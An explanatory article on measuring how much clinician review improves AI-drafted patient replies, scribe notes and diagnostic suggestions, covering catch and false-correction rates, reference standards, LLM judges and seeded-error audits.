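# Measuring what clinician review adds to AI outputs

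## What clinician sign-off does and what it means for it to add value

Clinician sign-off is a clinician's formal approval of an AI output, with or without changes, before the output takes effect. Hospitals use it for AI-drafted notes in the medical record, AI-drafted replies to patients, and software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), whose title is a common name for this arrangement, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend some version of it. Sign-off is meant to work by having a trained person notice when the AI system is wrong. A hospital can learn how often the reviewer does so, and how often the reviewer makes a correct output wrong, only by comparing its results with review to the results the same cases would have had without it. The difference is the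 counterfactual value of review.

### Three outputs that wait for a signature

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024 as they sent 919 replies to patients. The language model GPT-4, running inside the electronic health record, drafted each reply from the patient's message and parts of the chart, such as the medication list. The clinician saw the message and draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. No draft could go to a patient without a clinician's review.

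One pair of texts from that hospital concerns a patient who had caught norovirus and had a stool sample to send in. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician changed this to four weeks, mentioned further cultures if the result came back high, and added some sympathy. The two texts alone don't show whether the draft was wrong or either wait would have been fine.

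Visit notes involve a different sort of check. An ambient scribe, or ambient voice technology, records the consultation and turns it into a draft note. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter co-signed by the head of the UK medicines regulator, makes users responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the product's output before they rely on it for patient care. The clinician was in the room, so they review the note partly from memory, checking that the patient said what it records and that nothing is missing.

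A diagnostic recommendation may have no text to edit. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. An override, meaning rejecting or departing from the recommendation, requires the clinician to document the reasons and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, the override also delays a cancer diagnosis and exposes the clinician to liability.

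### Does AI help clinicians, or do clinicians help AI?

To find out whether clinician review adds value to AI outputs, a researcher compares AI plus clinician with AI alone, where the draft takes effect unreviewed. This is easy to confuse with testing whether AI helps clinicians, probably because both comparisons include clinicians who have the AI. But the baseline for that test is clinicians working alone.

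Suppose clinicians alone get 70 of 100 diagnoses right, AI alone gets 90, and clinicians who review the AI's diagnoses get 85. Clinicians get 15 more diagnoses right with the AI than without it, but five fewer than the AI gets alone. A hospital that only compared clinicians with and without AI would correctly report that the AI helped, but it would not learn whether clinician review improved on the AI's diagnoses.

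The standard vocabulary comes from a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Its term for a human with AI beating the human alone is *human augmentation*. *Human–AI synergy* means beating both the human alone and the AI alone. Synergy is a stricter test than the value of review requires. Swap the numbers above, so that clinicians alone get 90 and AI alone gets 70, with 85 together: there is no synergy, yet the review rescues 15 diagnoses that unreviewed AI would have got wrong. (The better advice to that hospital might be to switch off the AI.)

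Researchers have mostly studied augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis*, gathering 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI in all fields, each comparing people with AI against people alone. Only 171 of them, under 9%, came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In that subset, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone, though the result varied a good deal between experiments.

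### The four results of a review

If each output is either right or wrong, a review can end in four ways. In the thyroid nodule example, the tool is wrong if the nodule is benign, and the endocrinologist either removes the error by overriding the tool or lets it through by deferring to it. If the nodule is malignant, the tool is right, and the endocrinologist either keeps the correct output by accepting it or introduces an error by overriding it. The table shows what happens to 100 outputs during review, using illustrative numbers.

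| | Final version correct | Final version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft wrong** | 12 (error removed) | 8 (error passed) | 20 |
| **Draft correct** | 76 (correct output kept) | 4 (correct output made wrong) | 80 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Three rates describe everything in it. The error rate, *e*, is the share of drafts that are wrong: 20 of 100, or 20%. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong drafts whose error the reviewer removes: 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-correction rate, *s*, is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong: 4 of 80, or 5%. (If the reviewer replaces one error with another, the final version is still wrong and the output counts as an error passed.)

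AI alone leaves a share *e* of outputs wrong. Review leaves the errors that get past it, *e*·(1−*d*), plus the ones it creates, (1−*e*)·*s*. Subtracting the errors left with review from the errors left without it gives the basic identity:

net errors removed per output = *e*·*d* − (1−*e*)·*s*

For the table that is 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight fewer wrong outputs per hundred.

The catch rate applies only to wrong drafts and the false-correction rate only to correct ones, so review does less net good as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 5% and the reviewer stays the same, the sum becomes 0.03 − 0.0475, and review adds a net of nearly two errors per hundred outputs. Review breaks even at an error rate of *s*/(*s*+*d*), about 7.7% for this reviewer. At an error rate of 1%, the catch rate would have to be more than 99 times the false-correction rate for review to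 help overall.

The reviewer's performance probably would not stay the same, either. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns of automation complacency: people monitor a highly reliable system poorly and may miss the few errors it makes. In the identity, *d* falls along with *e*. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises a JAMA essay in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that clinicians who correct AI errors will probably make the AI's results worse. They argue that experts tend to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, which would raise *s*, and that clinicians who lean on AI may lose skill, which would lower *d*. Most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, and two of the four have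 financial interests in medical AI. The prediction is arithmetically possible, but whether it holds for a given tool depends on the three rates.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of advice-taking to suggest one way a competent physician can make a right answer wrong. The physician may not realise that the AI's recommendation already takes account of the key test results, count them twice, and move away from a correct conclusion. The physician can also make the opposite mistake and let an error through, by trusting the AI's output over their own assessment when the AI lacks some fact about the patient.

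Error counts from real notes often give only the net effect of review. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) checked 217 dictated notes against the audio at three stages: the software's draft, the version edited by a professional transcriptionist, and the note signed by the physician. Clinically significant errors fell from 468 to 41 and then to 21. The physicians' review accounts for the drop from 41 to 21, but they could have removed 20 errors and added none, or removed 30 and added ten, and the totals would be the same.

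The measured effect of sign-off also depends on the starting point. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, credits human review with cutting clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures match the share of Zhou's notes with at least one such error. The credit is fair for the two human checks together, but transcriptionists had already brought the share down to 14.7% before any physician signed.

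### Harm and time

A count of errors treats a clumsy phrase and a wrong dose alike. To fix that, let *h* be the average harm of the errors a reviewer removes, *g* the average harm of the errors a reviewer introduces, and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time per output, all in the same units. Then:

value of review per output = *e*·*d*·*h* − (1−*e*)·*s*·*g* − *c*

In the table, the reviewer removed 12 errors and introduced four. If the introduced errors are on average three times as harmful as the removed ones, the net benefit is zero, even without counting the time the review takes.

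The weight *h* covers only errors that the reviewer catches. A reviewer who corrects typos but overlooks a missing allergy can have a decent catch rate and a very small *h*. Omissions are a particular concern because the reviewer has to notice what is absent, and *For the record* reports that they may be especially hard to spot. It therefore makes sense to estimate *d* separately for each type of error and add up the results.

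*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* shows one way to weight errors. In this pilot, physicians scored each error in a sample of 356 draft notes from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if uncorrected. An error scored 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as one scored 2, so a hospital that wants to add scores together must first decide how much weight to give each score.

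In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a good part of the AI draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, against 157 for those who started from a blank page. By that comparison, AI saved clinicians almost no time. The value of review, however, should be measured against sending the draft unreviewed. That would have taken none of the clinician's time, so all 153 seconds count as time spent on review.

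Visit notes take longer. *For the record* cites a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note in simulation. At that pace, 100 notes take seven and a half hours, and if the review removed a net eight errors, as in the table, each would cost about 56 minutes. That is cheap for a wrong anticoagulant dose and absurd for a misplaced comma. (A hospital's full calculation has more terms, and comes later.)

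### Why routine records cannot supply the rates

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians accept AI outputs. In the table, the reviewer left 84 drafts alone and changed 16. A colleague who caught only four of the 20 errors and spoiled 12 of the 80 correct drafts would also accept 84 and change 16, but would leave the hospital with eight more errors per hundred drafts instead of eight fewer. The agreement rate depends on *e*, *d* and *s* together, so a hospital can't estimate them separately from agreement data alone, however much it collects.

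A trial of cash bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows the same gap. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomised whether a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation. The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the judge's misclassification rate did not change.

Clinicians in the Dutch study started from the draft in 58% of replies and edited it to widely varying degrees. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues took this as a sign of "safe use", but that inference looks weak because they did not score the sent replies for errors. A careful reviewer would use the drafts often and edit them a lot, but so would a careless one with strong views on tone.

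Signature rates are even less informative. Where the software requires a signature, the rate approaches 100% by design. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained the marks transcriptionists leave for words they could not make out, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. These errors are among the easiest to catch, since someone had already flagged them. Timestamps are also a poor measure of reading time. The gap between a note's return to the physician and the signature ranged from zero minutes to 146 days.

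Asking clinicians how well they review can't replace measuring *d* or *s*. Reviewers remember the errors they caught, but they don't know which errors they missed or which correct statements they changed in the belief that they were fixing something. Their confidence is therefore based on one cell of the table, *error removed*, while both rates also depend on the other cells. Confidence may also mislead because, according to AHRQ, people scrutinise an AI output less thoroughly when it matches what they already suspect, which is also when they are likely to feel surest. This argument rests more on psychology and logic than on measurements of clinicians' confidence.

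### What sign-off provides besides accuracy

A clinician's signature has effects that an error count doesn't measure. It names a person who answers for the output, and it changes the tool's legal position, sometimes by removing another safeguard. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (AGORA, 2024) requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and say how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The UK regulator's 2026 guidance leaves some AI scribes outside medical device rules if they only produce drafts for a clinician to review. US law has a similar test for decision-support software. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) lists, as one criterion for staying outside device regulation, that the professional can independently review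 the basis of a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it.

A hospital that dropped its review might therefore have to add a disclaimer or find that its AI tool is a regulated device. But the law also relies on this review when the share of errors it catches may be unknown. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the UK decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates because it depends on clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect the human has and what work demonstrates that effect.

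Toro-Tobon argues that clinician sign-off moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The move is incomplete, at least in England, where NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that NHS organisations may still be liable for claims arising from the use of AI. A named signatory is worth more to a patient if that person could have acted differently. According to the commentary behind Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, this requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene.

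Clinicians also provide contact with the patient. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, describes the provider in the room as someone "who presumably knows the patient". Some of that knowledge can improve accuracy, so it belongs in *d*. Some of the contact is just company. The clinician who answered the norovirus message wrote that it was annoying to have had stomach flu, and ended with "Get well soon!" Neither remark removes an error, so both have a value of zero in the identity.

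## Setting up the measurement: the alternative to review, the errors that count and the reference standard

Before a hospital can estimate a reviewer's catch rate or false-correction rate, it has to decide what it would do without the review, what counts as an error, which records to keep and who judges what was correct. Each choice can change the result substantially, so the hospital should write them all down before anyone sees any data.

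### What would happen without the review

The obvious alternative is to release every draft without review. In the earlier example, that left 20 of 100 outputs wrong, compared with 12 after review.

But a hospital that stopped having clinicians review every draft probably wouldn't stop checking them. It might have a second language model compare each draft with its source and pass only the suspicious ones to a clinician. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such checkers, known as LLM judges, on notes from three commercial AI scribes. After the researchers reset its threshold for those notes, one judge flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the notes with no verified error. If all 20 wrong drafts contain omissions and the same clinician reads only what the judge flags, about 11 drafts reach the clinician, who removes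 a net 3.7 errors. That is nearly half the benefit of full review, with about a tenth of the reading.

The model can also check the clinician's work, as in the study by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, where a language model alerted clinicians to possible errors in their notes and decisions. A hospital that already runs such a tool should leave it on in both arms of its comparison. Otherwise, the hospital will credit the reviewer for catching errors that the tool caught.

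Checking a sample of outputs after release takes even less clinician time. If the same clinician audits one released output in ten, the audit removes a net 0.8 errors per hundred outputs, and someone may have acted on those errors before the audit finds them. The audit is mostly useful for detecting a rise in the error rate.

The last alternative is no AI at all. Comparing against it helps in deciding whether to use the tool. The table uses an assumed error rate of ten outputs in 100 for clinicians working unaided.

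| Without full review, the hospital would ... | Wrong outputs per 100 | Net errors removed by full review, in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| release every draft at once | 20 | 8 |
| audit one in ten after release | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| have a second model choose drafts for a clinician | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| have clinicians write everything unaided | 10 (assumed) | −2 |

The reviewer is the same in every row. Only the alternative changes.

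Published studies don't give a dependable figure for the last row. In a Veterans Health Administration study announced by UW Medicine (2026), blinded raters scored human-written notes higher than those of AI scribes in all five test cases. For a patient with back pain, the scores were 43.8 and 20.3 out of 50, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*. But in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial that compared only 18 pairs of notes, AI notes scored slightly higher than clinicians' own, at 37.06 against 34.6 out of 40. A hospital that wants this comparison will have to score its own clinicians' unaided work.

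### Which errors count, and how much

A commission is wrong or invented content, and an omission is missing content. In *One note in three*, the companion to their paper on judges, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the 565 resulting notes. Some consultations were recordings of clinicians with actor patients and the others were simulated or scripted, so none involved a real patient. The audit found both kinds of error. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A clinician who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the scribe recorded the advice but left out the diagnosis.

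A hospital that wants a separate catch rate for each type of error needs rules for cases that are hard to classify. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". The researchers classed this as a commission because the note contains a false statement, but the allergy is also missing from the record. A fact in the wrong section of the note is harder to classify. Fox and colleagues looked at 40 possible omissions that their checking procedure had rejected, and found that ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician who looks only at the medication list might well call such a fact missing.

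The hospital must also decide whether to count findings, distinct errors or notes. Fox and colleagues had 618 verified findings, which came to roughly 265 distinct errors in 177 notes after they grouped repeats. A study could report any of these three numbers as its main result. For the four-way table of review results, the hospital must also define how serious an error has to be to make the whole note "wrong". Otherwise a reviewer who fixes a dose but overlooks a misspelling gets no credit for the correction.

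Harm grades supply the weights *h* and *g* from the value formula. Fox and colleagues used three. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. Written definitions like these seem to matter a lot. In the paper on judges, Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details without a rubric, and the models' agreement was 0.177 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models working from the written rubric reached 0.662. (The models and the items also differed between the two tests, so the rubric may not deserve all the credit.)

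Even with a rubric, some graders tend to grade higher or lower than others. A physician on the research team regraded 20 findings from the audit, raising four grades and lowering none. An outside clinician regraded 12 other findings and lowered three grades without raising any. With a single grader, a hospital could mistake how severely that person grades for an effect of the review. It is safer to have at least two people grade every error, without telling them whether the reviewer removed, missed or introduced it.

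### What to store

None of this works if the health record overwrites the draft when the clinician signs. For each output, the hospital should log:

- the untouched draft, including drafts that nobody used
- the model, its version, and the prompt or note template
- the final version, and whether the clinician accepted, edited or rejected the draft
- the times at which the system produced the draft and the clinician opened and signed it
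- the reviewer's role, and a code that links outputs by the same reviewer
- what the reviewer could see, such as the transcript, the recording, the chart or any warnings
- the source material itself, or a link to it

Storing both the AI draft and the final text is feasible at scale. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) uses 98,331 pairs of AI drafts and finalized note sections from clinics at the University of California, Irvine. The researchers excluded pairs in which the final text was empty. That is sensible in a study of wording, but a study of review should keep them, because an empty final text may mean that the clinician discarded the whole section.

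The model version can be harder to get. Fox and colleagues had no version identifier for any of the three scribes in the audit, so they could record only the dates they collected the notes. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, had more control because they built their own system at Johns Hopkins for testing AI on patient messages. They name the exact model release, number the versions of their prompts and record which prompt produced each output. A hospital that buys its scribe should ask the supplier for the same information, because a model update halfway through a study may change the error rate even if the reviewers work no differently.

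The field for what the reviewer could see is easy to forget. Access to the transcript may alone change a clinician's catch rate, because without it the clinician has to remember a dose instead of looking it up. Keeping the source also lets someone else check the note later. If the hospital deletes the recording when the note is signed, the note may be the only evidence left of what the patient said.

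### A standard that the signer has not shaped

Both versions need to be scored against an independent judgement. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) instead compared the drafts of a scribe at Included Health, a telehealth company, with the notes that clinicians went on to submit. It treated the submitted notes as the ground truth because clinicians had to review and edit every draft thoroughly. This is a reasonable way to measure how much clinicians edit, but it can't measure the value of their review because it defines the final version as correct. The catch rate is therefore 100% and the false-correction rate zero, however carelessly clinicians read the drafts.

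Having clinicians grade their own drafts is less circular, though still not independent. The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* did this with a survey, and those in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* randomly audited their own notes. A clinician who overlooks a missing allergy when signing will probably overlook it again on the survey. The draft then counts as correct, and the missed error is left out of the catch rate.

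Researchers often score AI notes against reference notes that clinicians wrote from scratch, using two public collections that pair these notes with recorded or simulated consultations. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of the reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common problem in the first collection. Other discrepancies turned a guess into a diagnosis, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite finding. A concise note can properly leave out some of what was said, so these counts probably overstate how bad the notes were as clinical documents. They are still poor reference standards, because an AI scribe that correctly recorded a fact the clinician had left out could lose marks for it.

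Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcript instead. A model that had not seen any note listed the facts a complete note should contain, each with a short supporting quotation, and further model checks removed or corrected weak entries. They tested the method on consultations they had scripted themselves. In the lists that passed the checks, it recovered 646 of 650 facts that the human authors had written down. A hospital could do something similar, with clinicians deciding which facts matter.

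A transcript is also an imperfect reference standard, because it omits examination findings that nobody spoke aloud and the speech itself may be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a simulation study with 20 interpreter errors, two scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into their notes. A reference standard based only on the interpreter's words would miss those errors. Outputs other than notes need different standards. Independent clinicians can judge a drafted reply against the patient's message and chart. Later test results may settle a diagnosis, although selective labels complicate the use of outcomes.

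The raters should be clinicians who did not sign the notes and do not know which version is the draft. Hiding this from them means removing edit marks and signatures, shuffling the order, and giving the two versions of a note to different raters or spacing them well apart. At least two raters should score each version, and the hospital should report how often they agreed before discussing their scores.

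Agreement may well be poor. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 (apparently kappa). They also cite an emergency-department study of the PDQI-9, the note-quality questionnaire that both AI-against-human comparisons above used in some form. In that study, two ratings of the same notes were almost uncorrelated (0.07).

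Raters may also agree too easily. Two clinicians checked samples of findings from the three-scribe audit without knowing which ones the AI panel had verified and which it had rejected. Between them they accepted 45 of 46 as genuine errors. Perhaps nearly all the findings were genuine, but clinicians who tend to accept any finding they are shown would have produced the same result. A hospital can test for this by mixing in some false findings, such as a claim that a note lacks a fact it plainly contains.

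### How much the instrument changes the count

The three-scribe audit includes a test of how much the review standard matters. AI models first searched every note and proposed 5,898 candidate errors of some importance. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates, with at least one in 31.3% of notes.

Fox and colleagues then had one of the same models re-judge the 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes, keeping the evidence and settings the same and changing only the instruction. The strict instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and to reject it when in doubt. The lenient one was to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

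| | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate errors verified | 9.3% | 79.0% |
| Notes with at least one verified error | 27.8% | 96.5% |

Changing the model also affected the results, though less. Under the strict instruction, the other developer's model verified 17.8% of candidates and found errors in 54.8% of notes.

Neither instruction gives the true rate. The two clinicians who checked samples also accepted all 13 of the important candidates that the strict panel had rejected. This suggests that working clinicians are closer to the lenient standard, but 13 is a small number. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, so they stand to gain if hospitals worry about this, but they have published their instructions and results, and anyone with accounts for the scribes can repeat the test.

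The audit didn't measure sign-off, but its numbers can go into the formula for net errors removed. The reviewer in the earlier example had a catch rate of 60% and a false-correction rate of 5%. With those rates, review removes a net 13 errors per hundred drafts if 27.8% of drafts are wrong, and 58 if 96.5% are wrong. In practice the reviewer's rates would change, because a lenient standard adds many small errors that a busy clinician might reasonably ignore. Also, only four of the 115 notes had no error under the lenient instruction, which is too few to estimate a false-correction rate.

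The standard can also change the ranking in a comparison. Two of the three scribes swapped ranks when the instruction changed. A hospital should therefore score drafts and final versions with the same instrument and ideally report the result under both a strict and a lenient standard. If review helps under both, the choice of standard matters less.

Human raters can be inaccurate too. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study of 385 simulated consultations, conducted by employees of the scribe vendor whose product it tested. Clinicians working without software help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have raised too many false alarms, and we can't tell which from the two percentages. The first possibility would be a problem for a study of sign-off, because if raters miss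 the same errors as the signing clinician, a poor review will look as though it had little to catch.

### What an automated judge can replace

Human raters are slow and inconsistent, so an LLM judge is an attractive substitute. It can apply the same instruction to thousands of drafts and final versions. In the audit, the search and checking for all 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees.

For commissions, that may be good enough for a first pass. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. A score of 0.5 means that the judge ranked the flawed note below the correct one no more often than chance. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions (added or altered content), but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge can look for an invented allergy in the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no phrase to look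 up, so the judge has to work out whether anything is absent.

Rewording the instructions barely helped. More room to reason helped some judges, and raised a plain judge's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. Judges did best when their task was to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. One such judge flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. It found 58.9% of the omissions that the rubric graded critical, but only four of 57 in which the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

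These figures come from notes with one planted error each. On real scribe output, at the same threshold, the judge flagged 44.2% of notes with no verified error, though some of those notes probably contained errors that the strict panel had not verified. The researchers got the 5.2% in the comparison of alternatives only after setting a new threshold on the real notes, and a hospital would have to set its own threshold on its own notes.

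A judge that misses omissions will also distort the measured value of review, in either direction. If the clinician adds a missing allergy, the judge may score the draft and the final version the same, so the results won't show the benefit. The judge may also miss the harm when the clinician deletes a correct sentence while tidying up. Because the hospital has stored both versions, it can reduce this problem by listing every addition and deletion and asking the judge about each. This won't detect a fact missing from both versions, which is an error that careless review lets through.

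A hospital could use a judge to search for commissions and flag possible omissions, and have clinicians check a sample of what it flags. Clinicians should also check a random sample of the notes it passes against the transcripts to find errors it missed. They still have to decide which missing facts matter and how much harm each omission could do.

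## Seeded-error audits

Scoring real drafts is slow because someone has to find the errors before checking whether the reviewer removed them. In a seeded-error audit, the hospital plants the errors itself. It gives clinicians a mix of drafts, some with one known error and some with none, then checks which errors remain after sign-off. The hospital measures the catch rate on the seeded drafts and the false-correction rate on the correct ones.

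### How to run one

1. Sample recent drafts from the system, keeping the usual mix of clinics and lengths.
2. Correct each draft against its source until it contains no error that the hospital would count.
3. Choose which errors to plant, and how serious they should be, from errors the system has actually made.
4. Plant one error in a copy of some drafts, and ask a second clinician to confirm that it is there.
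5. Shuffle the seeded and correct drafts, and keep the key away from reviewers and raters.
6. Let clinicians review and sign as usual, logging every edit and how long they take.
7. Ask raters who don't have the key to judge whether each final version is correct.
8. Stop every seeded draft before it reaches a patient or the record, whatever the clinician did to it.

Few drafts are clean enough under a lenient standard to use without repair, so the hospital will probably have to repair most of its sample. Repair can work well enough. In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of how to score radiology reports, radiologists read 16 reports with no planted errors twice each. They logged three errors in the 32 readings, none of them significant.

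The hospital can keep two versions of a correct draft, one untouched and one with a single fact changed, and show each clinician only one. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends matched pairs like this for testing AI models that evaluate laboratory results. If the wording or length changes along with the fact, it is hard to tell which change the model or clinician responded to.

The planted errors should be ones the system has been found to make. In the three-scribe audit, the largest group of verified errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication, and two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. A hospital using those scribes would delete allergies from notes and add examinations that never happened. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct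 or containing one planted error, built to test whether AI models can find medical mistakes. Its five error types, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, come from the most common questions on medical board exams. None is an omission, yet Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

A planted error should change the meaning without looking odd. The instructions in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) allow one error per sentence and rule out rewordings that keep the meaning, such as replacing "multiple" with "several". They also require the report to read naturally after a deletion.

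Omissions are hard to plant because facts are often repeated in clinical notes. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts recorded in their corrected notes appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If an auditor deletes an allergy from the allergy list but overlooks it in the treatment plan, the reviewer will be marked down for missing an omission even though the note still mentions the allergy.

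The people who plant errors may also misjudge which ones matter. Every error planted for *RadMatch* was meant to be clinically significant, but radiologists who did not know the plan graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. Clinicians who did not plant the errors should grade the significance of each one before the audit starts. Otherwise, a low catch rate may only mean that reviewers reasonably ignored insignificant errors.

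The audit scores the final version because a reviewer can notice that something is wrong without correcting it. Two doctors who tested *MEDEC* had to say whether each text contained an error and, if so, in which sentence. On the real hospital notes, one of them was right about whether there was an error 76% of the time, but right about the sentence only 42% of the time.

### Simulation or live seeding

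In a simulation, clinicians review the test drafts on a copy of the software, away from patients. Gleason and colleagues argue for using an isolated environment for patient messages, where even a minor ambiguity can compromise care. The hospital can plant potentially fatal errors without harming anyone, but it still has to protect the privacy of the patients whose drafts it uses. Ben Abacha and colleagues planted errors in their hospital notes, ran the notes through de-identification software, and then had two people check each one independently.

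Simulation suits drafted replies better than visit notes. A clinician can normally check a reply using only what is on the screen, but usually checks a visit note partly from memory. A reviewer who wasn't in the room can't know that the patient never mentioned an aspirin allergy. A transcript would supply that information, but it would make the test less realistic if reviewers don't have one for most of their daily work. The closest imitation of real review is to have the clinician see an actor playing the patient, then review the scribe's note of that consultation with an error planted in it.

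Live seeding puts test cases into ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of an urban hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, slowly enough that cancer did not become markedly more common in the radiologists' daily reading.

A hospital can test how well clinicians review drafted replies by sending them messages from fictitious patients and seeding errors in the drafts. No real patient waits for an answer, and the software can hold back anything addressed to a fictitious account. Seeding errors in drafts for real patients is much riskier, even if the software blocks the signed version, because a clinician may read a wrong dose in the draft and prescribe it before signing. Someone would also have to give the clinician the correct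 draft afterwards, which requires a second review. Hospitals should therefore seed serious errors only in simulations or in drafts for fictitious patients, and check that the block works before the audit starts.

Consent is simpler for clinicians than for patients. The hospital can tell clinicians that some drafts over the next few months will contain planted errors, without saying which drafts or when, and ask them to agree. It should also promise not to use the results for discipline, since each person will see too few planted errors to be judged on them. A patient whose own draft contains a planted error takes on a risk for no personal benefit, and an ethics committee would have to decide whether that is acceptable and whether the patient must agree first. Planting the errors in drafts about fictitious patients mostly avoids this problem.

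### Biro and colleagues' test of drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated audit of AI-drafted replies to patients and reported it in *npj Digital Medicine* under the title *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed drafts answering 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

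Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each of the four erroneous drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address the error adequately, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, each physician missed 66.6% of these drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four, so the other 19 "sent" at least one reply containing an error.

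Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft without any edits. More than that missed each error, so four to eight physicians per error edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have wrongly counted these reviews as careful.

The study provides little evidence about which types of error physicians miss. Five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, the low end of the range above, but in a group this small the difference between five catches and seven could easily be chance. Fox and colleagues, comparing the study with their own work on AI judges, report that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and objective errors. This is a little surprising if omissions are especially hard to spot. It is also uncomfortable that the physicians did no better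 on an error involving a sick child than on errors such as a misspelled drug name. But the study tested only four errors, and another four might have given a different pattern.

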